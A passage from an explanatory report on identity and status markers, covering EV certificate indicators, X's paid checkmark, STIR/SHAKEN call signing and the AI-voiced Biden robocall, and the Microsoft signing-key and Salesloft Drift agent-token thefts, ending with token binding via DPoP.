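| Offers to fill in a saved card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
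| Visits on which users opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People opened the panel by clicking on the indicator, so a large company name may have drawn curious or accidental clicks. The card figures are less precise than the others, and their margin of error does not rule out a change of one or two percentage points.

Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at 20 of the most visited EV sites, using three measures for each. With 60 comparisons, about three should look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a much stricter one. One site still showed a significant difference. People who did not see its company name visited it 14.31 times on average, compared with 18.57 for those who did. Some of them may have noticed that the name was missing, although the figures do not adjust for how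 much each person browsed overall.

The experiment simulated a fake site that was perfect except for the missing company name. On a cruder fake, a missing name might prompt someone to recheck the address, but the data could not show this. The data also could not show whether people protected themselves in other ways, such as typing a throwaway password.

Thompson and colleagues tested Carroll's scenario more directly in a survey. They showed 592 people in the US a PayPal login page and 650 people in the UK an HSBC one. The company name was always right, but the country code beside it was correct, absent, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. People's comfort with logging in did not differ significantly between the versions. At most 8% of any US group and 5% of any UK group mentioned something odd about the code, and one person who did notice wrote that "it seems legit". People are probably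 more alert when answering questions about a screenshot than when paying a bill, so these figures may overstate how well the indicator works.

The web address, which browsers still displayed, did little better. In another survey, 1,180 people saw a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, with Google's name in front. Asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google. Thompson and colleagues tried six new ways of emphasising the real domain, and none significantly changed people's willingness to log in. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, likewise found that people were confident they could identify a site from its address but remained vulnerable to disguised addresses.

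### Browsers move the name out of sight

Apple had already dropped the company name from Safari in 2018, leaving only a green address. Chrome 77 and Firefox 70, scheduled for September and October 2019, moved the name into a panel that opens when the user clicks the padlock. The team at Chromium, the project on which Chrome is based, acknowledged that no single study proved the indicator useless or beyond repair. But it judged that the indicator did not merit such a prominent position, given the research as a whole, the space the name took up and the confusion some names caused. Writing for Mozilla, Hofmann (2019) added in *Intent to Ship* that nobody had fixed the problem of different companies having the same name in the 18 months since the Stripe demonstration.

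Thompson and colleagues recommended interrupting people with a warning when something looks wrong, because redesigned warnings had changed behaviour in earlier research. Firefox 70 took a small step in that direction by putting a crossed-out lock on unencrypted pages (Mozilla, *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70*, 2019), though a small icon is still easy to overlook.

### The certificate industry's defence

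The PKI Consortium's main argument was that phishers avoid EV certificates. It cited a study of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites, none of which had one. *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (2019), a Georgia Tech study by Saltaformaggio and Konte, also supported this argument. Of about 2.6 million domains with EV certificates, it found only 382 in lists of suspicious sites, in traffic from malicious software or in criminals' forums. Sectigo's *Study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars* discloses that one of its brands funded the Georgia Tech study on a "no strings" basis.

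Saltaformaggio and Konte put the chance that an EV certificate belongs to a bad domain below 0.013%. Their own counts give 0.0147%. The figures differ because their significance test subtracts two numbers in the wrong order. The risk is tiny either way, but they gave no comparable figure for ordinary certificates, and their count doesn't measure whether the indicator protected anyone. Phishers might avoid EV certificates because the checks deter them, or because victims hand over their passwords even when a site has no EV certificate. The Chrome experiment favours the second explanation.

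The PKI Consortium also cited figures that show why a missing company name was such a weak warning. Among sites with certificates, 7% of harmless sites and 0.4% of phishing sites had EV certificates. The indicator was therefore 17.5 times as common on harmless sites, so seeing it was good evidence that a site was harmless. But 99.6% of phishing sites and 93% of harmless sites lacked it, so its absence was only 1.07 times as common on phishing sites. Someone who thought a site had a 1% chance of being fraudulent should have raised that to about 1.07% on seeing no company name. A regular customer who knew that the bank normally displayed its name could learn much more from its absence, but only if they remembered this and looked.

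The PKI Consortium compared the indicator to a seat belt, which people notice when it is missing. That comparison works only if nearly every legitimate site has the indicator. The group fairly noted that browsers kept changing the design and never taught people what it meant. A consistent, well-explained version might have done better, though earlier research gives limited support for this. Thompson and colleagues describe a study of 28 people in which half noticed a more prominent design, but few seemed to use it in their decisions.

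The industry also argued that a phisher would lose the certificate after one campaign, and that the company behind it would go on a list of banned applicants. Carroll's costs suggest that replacing the certificate and the company would not be expensive. An EV certificate should at least lead the police to a legal entity, but the entity's register entry may not lead them much further. The Kentucky Secretary of State's record for *Stripe, Inc* lists the company's main office at the address of its registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on the company's behalf.

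When Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, forwarded Mozilla's plan to a security mailing list, the software executive Jakob Bohm replied that browsers had caused the confusion by showing too little of the certificate. Displaying the state would have distinguished the two companies named Stripe for anyone who knew which state to expect. But few people noticed a Russian country code on a bank's page, so it seems unlikely that many would have noticed Kentucky. Jonathan (2019), another contributor, noted that PayPal's company name had not appeared in Chrome on Windows since early 2018. PayPal had not fixed this, although it is a favourite target of phishers.

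### X's blue checkmark

Unlike extended validation certificates, the blue checkmark on X, formerly Twitter, was a familiar symbol, but its meaning changed. The company turned it from a sign of user verification into a paid feature, according to EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025).

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of that to the checkmark and the rest to failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the checkmark deceptive because anyone could pay for "verified" status. The law does not require platforms to verify their users, as the Polish regulator's *European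 Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (UKE, 2025) notes, but X's badge broke it by suggesting a check that the badge no longer represented.

The checkmark is an image that X displays, with no signature for outsiders to check. A signature would have proved only that X had awarded the badge, which nobody disputed. The issuer of a signed status marker can also loosen its standards, as X did, and its signatures will still verify.

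X announced on 20 February 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency obligations and giving researchers access to data. The case was still before the court in late September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X. Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that the Commission was ready to defend the fine.

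### Whether software verifiers do better

A program can check every certificate it receives without getting tired or distracted, and it can compare the details that browsers left out. If a company's payment software has stored the Delaware Stripe's registration number, it can reject the Kentucky certificate. But someone has to enter that number first and make sure it belongs to the right company, because the name "Stripe, Inc" alone doesn't identify which one the software's owner meant.

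DigiCert had automated part of this task. According to Rowley and Hollebeek, its software compared each EV request with the certificates DigiCert had already issued and stopped any request that repeated another customer's company name. Staff then asked the existing customer for permission, and unresolved cases went to a dispute process that the company admitted was poorly defined. The first business to order a certificate could effectively reserve a name that others had an equal right to use. Rowley and Hollebeek suggested adding registered trademarks or Legal Entity Identifiers, which are international reference numbers for companies. Software can easily check a unique number, but few customers would recognise their bank's number.

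Someone must also decide what the software does when a marker is missing. Chrome's pinning rule worked because Google knew what its own sites should present, but a shop doesn't know what to expect from an unfamiliar AI agent. Suppose that half of all genuine agents carried the marker and no impostor did. A missing marker would be twice as common among impostors as among genuine agents, but a shop that refused every unmarked agent would turn away half of the genuine ones. If 95% of genuine agents carried it, a missing marker would be 20 times as common among impostors, and the shop would turn away only one genuine agent in 20.

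Only software that compares exact values has these advantages. An AI agent that judges whether a company name or another agent's description of itself sounds right can make the same mistake as a person. The agent that trusted a stranger's display name did so.

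## Signed caller ID: what happened when telephone networks had to sign calls

The United States ordered telephone companies to sign calls, with a deadline in 2021, a power that a shop doesn't have over every honest AI agent. In August 2026, by one company's count, just over half of calls reached the receiving carrier with a signature. Many illegal calls were also signed, often with the highest grade of signature.

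Telephone networks used to pass on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, so a fraudster could make a call appear to come from a bank. This is called spoofing, and it also has honest uses. A business with many lines may want all its calls to show its main number, so a carrier can't block every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from.

### How carriers sign and check a call

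The signing system goes by the name STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of acronyms for the technical standards behind it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, describes how it works. A typical call goes through these steps:

1. A customer places a call and supplies the number to display.
2. The customer's carrier, known as the originating carrier, considers what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to that number. It then chooses one of three attestation levels: A, B or C.
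3. The carrier writes the calling number, the level and its own name into a small token and signs it. It attaches the token to the message that sets up the call, with an address where other carriers can get its public key.
4. Any carriers in between pass the token along.
5. The receiving carrier checks the signature. It can then use the result, together with other clues, to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

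The token also contains the number dialled and the time, so a copied token is of little use for a different call.

| Level | What the originating carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, it knows the customer, and it has verified that the customer may use this number. |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number. |
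| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the tests for A or B. |

A valid signature therefore doesn't show that the number is genuine. The carrier vouches for the number only when it chooses A. With a B or C, the number may still be genuine, but the carrier doesn't know enough to be sure.

A carrier needs a certificate before it can sign calls. In 2018, the telecommunications industry set up the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority to govern the system (STI-GA, 2026). The Governance Authority makes the policy, and a company called iconectiv administers it. Iconectiv gives each approved carrier a credential, which the carrier presents to one of 11 approved certification authorities to get its certificate. The carrier must present the credential again to replace an expired certificate, so a carrier that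 loses its credential cannot renew.

The certificate confirms who the carrier is and that it may sign calls. Neither iconectiv nor the certification authorities check the carrier's customers. The carrier is responsible for checking them, and it earns money from the calls it vouches for. A carrier can also sign a call that shows a number it never assigned, just as almost any certificate authority can sign a certificate for any website.

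### What US law requires

Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. The act and the FCC's rules required carriers to start signing and checking calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that Congress allowed extensions for carriers that faced undue hardship or depended on older equipment. Carriers with extensions had to run a programme against illegal robocalls (automated calls that usually play a recorded message).

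The FCC later extended the signing requirement to companies that relay calls between other carriers. Since the end of 2023, according to the FCC, these companies have had to sign any unsigned internet call they receive directly from the US carrier that originated it. Every carrier must also describe its precautions in a public database, which now holds more than 11,000 filings. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed there, so the FCC can cut a company off by removing its filing.

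### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters there received 9,581 calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about the calls.

The consultant Steve Kramer had organised the calls. An FCC commissioner said Kramer had needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording. Life Corporation transmitted the calls to Lingo Telecom, a Texas carrier, which put many of them on the public network. Lingo signed 3,978 of them, all at level A.

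The settlement in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) describes how that happened. Lingo gave an A to calls from numbers it had assigned to the customer itself. It also let some customers use numbers from other carriers, and gave those calls an A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their link to the numbers. Life Corporation had signed such a certification. Lingo had also previously researched the company and had 16 years of experience with its traffic, but did nothing more to find out whether Life Corporation's customers had any right to the operative's number.

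Lingo's certificate was genuine and its signatures were valid. The failure was mis-issuance, because Lingo signed a statement about the number on its customer's word. It should have signed the calls at level B, since it knew Life Corporation but had not verified the number. In its original notice against Lingo, the FCC argued that the incorrect A level made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged as suspicious. That is plausible, but carriers deliver B-level calls every day, so the calls might well have reached the same voters if Lingo had signed them correctly.

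A correct level A signature would not have protected voters either, because the token covers only the caller's number, not what the caller says. If Kramer had used a number Lingo had assigned him, Lingo could properly have signed the calls at level A, and voters would still have heard the imitation of Biden's voice. Separate rules cover artificial voices, and those rules may change. In October 2026, the Associated Press' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported on a petition to let political groups use such voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones.

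The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo in May 2024 and settled in August for $1 million and a plan to improve compliance. In September, the FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million for breaking the Truth in Caller ID Act. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. He never appeared in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and others, and a federal court entered a default judgment against him.

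Investigators identified Lingo fairly quickly, and the FCC sent it a cease-and-desist letter 16 days after the calls, two weeks after the primary. Signatures are more useful for finding out which carrier let a call in than for stopping the call. Each signature identifies the carrier that made it, and the industry group that traces suspicious calls relies partly on them.

### Top-level signatures on illegal calls

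Lingo's mistake was common. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. Numeracle, a company that helps businesses manage their identity on calls, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A. It said that among the carriers that signed the most robocalls, 93.4% of robocall traffic had an A.

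More recent figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software and collects data on calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other carriers. The last column of the table applies TransNexus' percentages to 100,000 calls.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 100,000 calls received |
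|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 541 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 217 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 624 |

A call with an A level was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with a C. But there were so many A calls that they still made up about 39% of the robocalls in the table (541 of 1,382). Among the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71% of all calls had an A.

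A robocall can come from a number that the caller has the right to use. Some robocalls are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminder to a customer who agreed to receive it, and a fraudster can make illegal ones from a number that a carrier assigned to them. An A attestation on such a call is accurate. The bankers' sample is better evidence of false attestation because every call in it displayed a number that the caller had no right to use.

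The FCC gives two somewhat inconsistent explanations for the false attestations. It calls vague standards the "primary cause", but says a little later that the main driver is dishonest carriers.

The first explanation has some merit. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and its only guidance is that a carrier's reputation may depend on how strict it is. The originating carrier often lacks the facts to decide, a problem the FCC calls the "knowledge gap". A company may rent its numbers from one carrier and make its calls through another, as in the Lingo case. Or it may buy its service from a reseller that bought it from another reseller, so the carrier signing the call has never heard of the caller.

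Vague standards don't explain every undeserved A, though. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for carriers, found that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. It is hard to see how a carrier could have verified a customer's right to an invalid number under any reading of the standard. ZipDX, another company that monitors calls, found that illegal calls were also concentrated among a few carriers, with 25 accounting for 80% of those it analysed and 45 for 90%.

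Money is part of the reason. Numeracle pointed out that carriers earn more when they carry more traffic, whether or not the calls are honest. The same incentive affects the companies further along the route. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from a company called SK Teleco even after repeated traces had led back to it. (Numeracle and ZipDX both have commercial interests in how the FCC responds.)

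Larger carriers say the answer is enforcement. Verizon asked the FCC to concentrate on carriers that abuse the system, because their false signatures damage the tools that honest carriers are building. The latest TNS robocall survey reports "decreased assurance" that calls with an A, the top level, are legitimate.

The governing body can withdraw a carrier's credential, but the FCC wants it to look for violations more actively. FCC staff have heard anecdotal evidence that certain certification authorities issue certificates to a disproportionate number of the carriers that sign falsely. As far as the FCC knows, the governing body has never suspended or removed a certification authority. Browser makers have done so several times on the web, where the dangerous mistake is issuing a certificate in the wrong name. A telephone certificate can be correct and still help a fraudster, because its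 owner makes the false statements later, when signing calls.

### Calls that lose their signatures

Almost half of calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus put the signed share at 54.8% in August 2026, the highest it had recorded. (The three levels in the table add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus' published breakdown does not explain the difference.) TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025) reported that the signed share had fallen steadily since October 2024, to 38.2%.

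Many of the calls that arrived without a signature had probably been signed at the start. The signed token travels in the set-up message of an internet-based call, and older switched networks can't carry it. If a call crosses any older network, the token is lost, and the receiving carrier can't distinguish the call from one that was never signed.

Large carriers have mostly replaced their old equipment and connect to each other directly. According to TNS (2025), 84% of traffic between seven of the biggest US carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% for smaller carriers. The national average is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular call will arrive signed. Nearly all of a bank's calls may arrive signed when its carrier has a modern link to the customer's carrier, while most of its calls to a rural town arrive unsigned.

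Some of the losses may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus said it suspected that some carriers were sending calls through older segments to remove their own names from calls they had signed. A carrier that does this loses any benefit of the signature, but its calls become harder for investigators to trace back to it. Those calls can also look no worse than an honest rural telephone company's.

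### What a missing signature is worth

A receiving carrier has to decide what to do with unsigned calls. Suppose 1,000 calls display a bank's number, 900 of them genuine and 100 false, and none of the false calls is signed.

If 60% of the genuine calls are signed, 540 arrive with a signature and 360 without. The carrier then has 460 unsigned calls, of which 100, or 22%, are fraudulent. Blocking them all would stop every fraudulent call, but also 360 genuine calls from the bank, perhaps including some fraud warnings.

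If 99% of the genuine calls are signed, only 9 arrive unsigned. The carrier then receives 109 unsigned calls, and 92% of them are fraudulent. Blocking all 109 still stops the 100 fraudulent calls, and the bank now loses only 9 genuine ones.

| Genuine calls that arrive signed | Genuine calls lost by blocking all unsigned calls | Share of unsigned calls that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 22% |
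| 80% | 180 | 36% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

Most of the improvement in detecting false calls comes late in adoption, because an unsigned call is more likely to be genuine than false until about 89% of genuine calls are signed. Carriers that adopt signing early pay for it while a missing signature is still weak evidence that a call is false, which is one reason to make signing compulsory. The same calculation applies to websites deciding how to treat AI agents that don't sign their web requests.

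The result also depends on how common fraud is. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls were false and 99% of the genuine ones were signed, about 10 genuine calls and 10 false ones would arrive unsigned, so half of the calls blocked for lacking a signature would be genuine. If fraudsters rarely imitate a bank, nearly all of its calls must be signed before its customers' carriers can safely reject unsigned ones.

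The assumption that no false call is signed is optimistic, given what the bankers found. Suppose half of the 100 false calls are signed, along with 99% of genuine calls. Blocking unsigned calls then stops only 50 false calls. The other 50 get through among 941 signed calls, so about one signed call in 19 is false. People who have learned to trust signed calls may be more easily deceived by these false ones.

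A bank might try to avoid this problem by having its own carrier sign every call and asking other carriers to reject any call that shows its number without that carrier's signature, much as Chrome's pinning rule did for Google's sites. But a bank doesn't control the route its calls take, and a single old switch along the way could make its genuine calls look suspicious.

### Tighter rules on carriers

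Some carriers had been paying other companies to sign calls for them, which left a gap in accountability. The FCC closed that gap with a rule adopted in November 2024. A carrier may still hire someone to do the technical work, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate (FCC, *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules*, 2025). The signature then identifies the company responsible for the claim. The rule took effect on 18 September 2025 (TLP, *FCC Publishes 3rd Party Caller ID Authentication Rules in Fed. Reg*, 2025).

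Other new rules concern access to telephone numbers, because a fraudster with a properly assigned number doesn't need to spoof one. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) extended its robocall certification requirements to more of the internet telephone companies that obtain numbers directly. It said robocallers had used the growing number of such companies to get around signing and tracing. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. Concerns about espionage also motivated the vote.

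Under the FCC's proposals of May 2026, an originating carrier could give a call an A attestation if it had assigned the number to the customer. If another carrier had assigned it, the customer could present a delegate certificate, in which the assigning carrier confirms the customer's right to use the number. Life Corporation's general promise would not have been enough for an A under that rule, and it would have needed a certificate from the carrier that had assigned the operative's number. Delegate certificates rely on the assigning carrier, which should know who it gave the number to, though a dishonest carrier could still certify the wrong customer.

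Carriers would also have to investigate the companies that send them calls and refuse service to likely sources of illegal calls. The FCC considers this more practical than equally strict checks on every subscriber, because there are about 11,000 carriers but 471 million telephone connections. In October 2025, the FCC separately proposed that carriers not show customers an A-level indicator unless they also show a verified caller name. An A confirms only that the caller has a right to use the number, but people could easily take it as proof of who is calling.

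The most drastic proposal, as summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), would require phone companies to reject unauthenticated internet-based calls at every point along the route. For calls on older networks, which need a different solution, the FCC proposed in 2025 to require other forms of authentication. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* explains that relay companies would have to pass on the authentication information unaltered in most cases. The May 2026 proposals would also make a relay company sign any unsigned call it receives from an older network.

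That last measure would raise the share of signed calls, perhaps quickly. But a relay company usually has no relationship with the caller, so under the standard it would have to give the call a C. Many calls that now arrive unsigned would then arrive with a signature that confirms neither the caller nor the number, and the receiving carrier would have to repeat the calculation above for C calls. It might block some callers who have little choice about getting a C. Convo, which provides relay calls through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its Deaf users' calls may receive a C and that carriers could wrongly block them or mark them as spam.

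## Stolen keys: Microsoft's signing key and the Drift chat agent's tokens

Lingo signed false calls with its own key, and investigators used the signatures to trace the calls to the company. When a thief signs something with a copied key, the signature identifies the key's owner instead of the thief. In 2023, intruders used a copied Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Two years later, other intruders stole credentials belonging to an AI chat agent called Drift and used them to copy records from companies that had installed it.

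Both thefts gave the intruders working tokens. A token is a short piece of data that a program sends to a service instead of a password. It typically records who the holder is, what they may do and when the permission ends, so a signed token is both an identity marker and a status marker.

### A key from 2016

After someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail servers accept it if the signature matches a public key they trust. Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for company and government accounts.

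The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of the theft. The Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021, but the company missed that date. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys manually and infrequently, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of the active keys.

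The key should still have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up Microsoft's current public keys, so Microsoft listed its consumer and enterprise keys together. It did not adequately update the software libraries that check tokens, and some applications, including mail, could not distinguish the two kinds of key. The mail system therefore accepted a token for a government mailbox even though the key that signed it had no authority over government accounts. Browsers have a similar weakness by design, because they accept a certificate for any website from almost any authority on their list.

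The key and this flaw together let the intruders open essentially any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft thinks they limited their targets to avoid detection. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the US. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon, and the intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators believe it spies for China.

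### Why the forged tokens looked genuine

A signature is calculated from the private key and the message, and it contains no record of whose computer did the calculation. In the earlier example with small numbers, the private key was 7 and a message with fingerprint 4 had the signature 16. A thief who learns the 7 can also calculate 16, and that signature passes the pharmacy's check. Checking more carefully or asking a second verifier would not help, because the signature is correct for the public key they would all use.

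The thief can also create a token for any user, with any permission the service recognises and any expiry date it will accept. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo, who co-wrote NIST's guidance on protecting tokens, says a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with.

DigiNotar's intruder had to keep returning to the company's servers to have false certificates signed. Someone with a copy of the key can produce signatures on their own computer, leaving no record in the owner's systems. Nobody has shown that the intruders in the Microsoft attack broke the signature scheme, and it still stopped people who didn't have the key. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later tried to recreate the attack, it could imitate the way the intruders downloaded email but could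 not forge a token without the key.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, a month after the first known break-in, the department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared how applications were accessing mailboxes with their normal behaviour. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but staff investigated and called Microsoft that day.

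Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, working from Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

Microsoft then blocked the key and cleared stored data from other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. The intruders switched almost at once to phishing the same mailboxes, which suggests that the block worked. Microsoft's systems no longer used the old key, so every token signed with it had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search for victims with some confidence. Forgeries made with a key in daily use would have been much harder to separate from genuine tokens. Microsoft dated the first break-ins to 15 May, but it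 normally kept logs for only 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that they may have begun earlier.

Warning the victims was hard because some took Microsoft's messages for spam. Congressman Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. He learned from the FBI that someone had been in his account.

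### What Microsoft could not explain

When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had copied the key when it was created and that a quantum computer had broken the cryptography.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the file recording the crash had accidentally included the key, and that staff had moved the file to a less protected network. The same group had broken into that network in 2021 through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash file containing the key, but it did not correct the post for six months. Its leading theory remained that the key had left the secure system through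 some operational error. It had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 break-in with the 2023 attack.

Without an explanation of how the stolen key got out, Microsoft could block the key but could not show that it had closed that route or that the intruders had taken nothing else. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed "a cascade of security failures" at Microsoft.

### The Drift chat agent's tokens

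The second group of intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI agent that chats with a business's prospective customers, rather than a signing key. Salesloft, a sales software company, sold Drift to businesses, many of which connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. A business approves this connection once, and Salesforce then gives Drift tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets one program use another service without knowing the customer's password. An access token opens the account for a limited time, and a refresh token lets the program get new access tokens without anyone logging in again.

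Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been inside its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm MWE. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google's threat intelligence group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The data included user lists, sales records and support cases. The thieves then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which people sometimes paste into support requests. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves' main purpose was to collect these credentials. MWE reports that some affected companies think the thieves wanted customer contacts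 and support records for later attacks.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number of confirmed thefts may be lower, since an organisation could have a vulnerable connection without losing data.

The thieves presented tokens that Salesforce had issued to Drift, and Salesforce gave them the access that each customer had approved for Drift. This was a simple form of agent impersonation. The thieves did not hijack Drift or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and they did not have to persuade anyone.

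On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, however, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the connection and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the platform as compromised.

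Revoking Drift's tokens could not cancel a password that the thieves had found in a support case. Each company had to search its own records for such secrets and replace them. Thieves can also use a stolen token to create new credentials. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a CISA test in which testers used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential that survived the victim's initial response. Wes recommends measuring the time until the intruder has lost access to every important system, because a successful revocation command doesn't show that access has ended.

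### Agent keys exposed on Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, anyone could read the keys of about 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, the site's database lacked the rules that should have limited what each visitor could see. Wiz found the problem within minutes, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found it independently.

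Each agent's record included its API key, and anyone with that key could post and send messages as the agent. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. In a few of those conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, less than two hours later, hid the agents' keys, but until 00:44 an impostor could still rewrite any agent's posts without its key. If the agents had signed their posts with their own private keys, readers with a trustworthy copy of the public keys could have detected the changes. The final fix came at 01:00, but any keys already copied would have kept working until they were replaced.

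Before the leak, a Moltbook key showed only that its holder controlled a particular account, and afterwards it no longer showed even that. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and nothing limited how many one person could register. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the platform could not tell an AI agent from "a human with a script".

### Bearer tokens and signing keys

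The credentials from Drift and Moltbook were bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Some bearer tokens carry an issuer's signature, and others are random strings that the service looks up. A signature prevents a thief from changing what the token permits, but it doesn't limit who can use it.

The owner of a signing key never needs to show it to anyone, so it should be easier to keep secret than a token, but a thief who gets the key can produce new tokens at will.

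| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What ends the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A bearer access token | Use one account or program's access until the token expires | Expiry, or revoking the token |
| A refresh token | Keep getting new access tokens | Revoking it and any access tokens obtained with it |
| An agent's own private key | Sign as that agent | Every verifier rejecting the key |
| An issuer's signing key | Make tokens for any user the key covers | Every verifier rejecting the key, which also cancels its genuine tokens |

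The Drift case shows that a theft of the kind described in the table's first two rows can still be large. Salesloft held many customers' tokens in one place, so the thieves gained access to hundreds of organisations even though they could not create new tokens.

### Tokens bound to a key

A service can make a copied token useless by requiring proof that the sender also holds a particular private key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). It works like this:

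1. The agent generates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token and signs the token.
3. The agent sends the token with each request, along with its public key and a fresh signature on the request, which also prevents replay.
4. The service checks the issuer's signature, then checks that the public key matches the fingerprint and that the fresh signature is valid.

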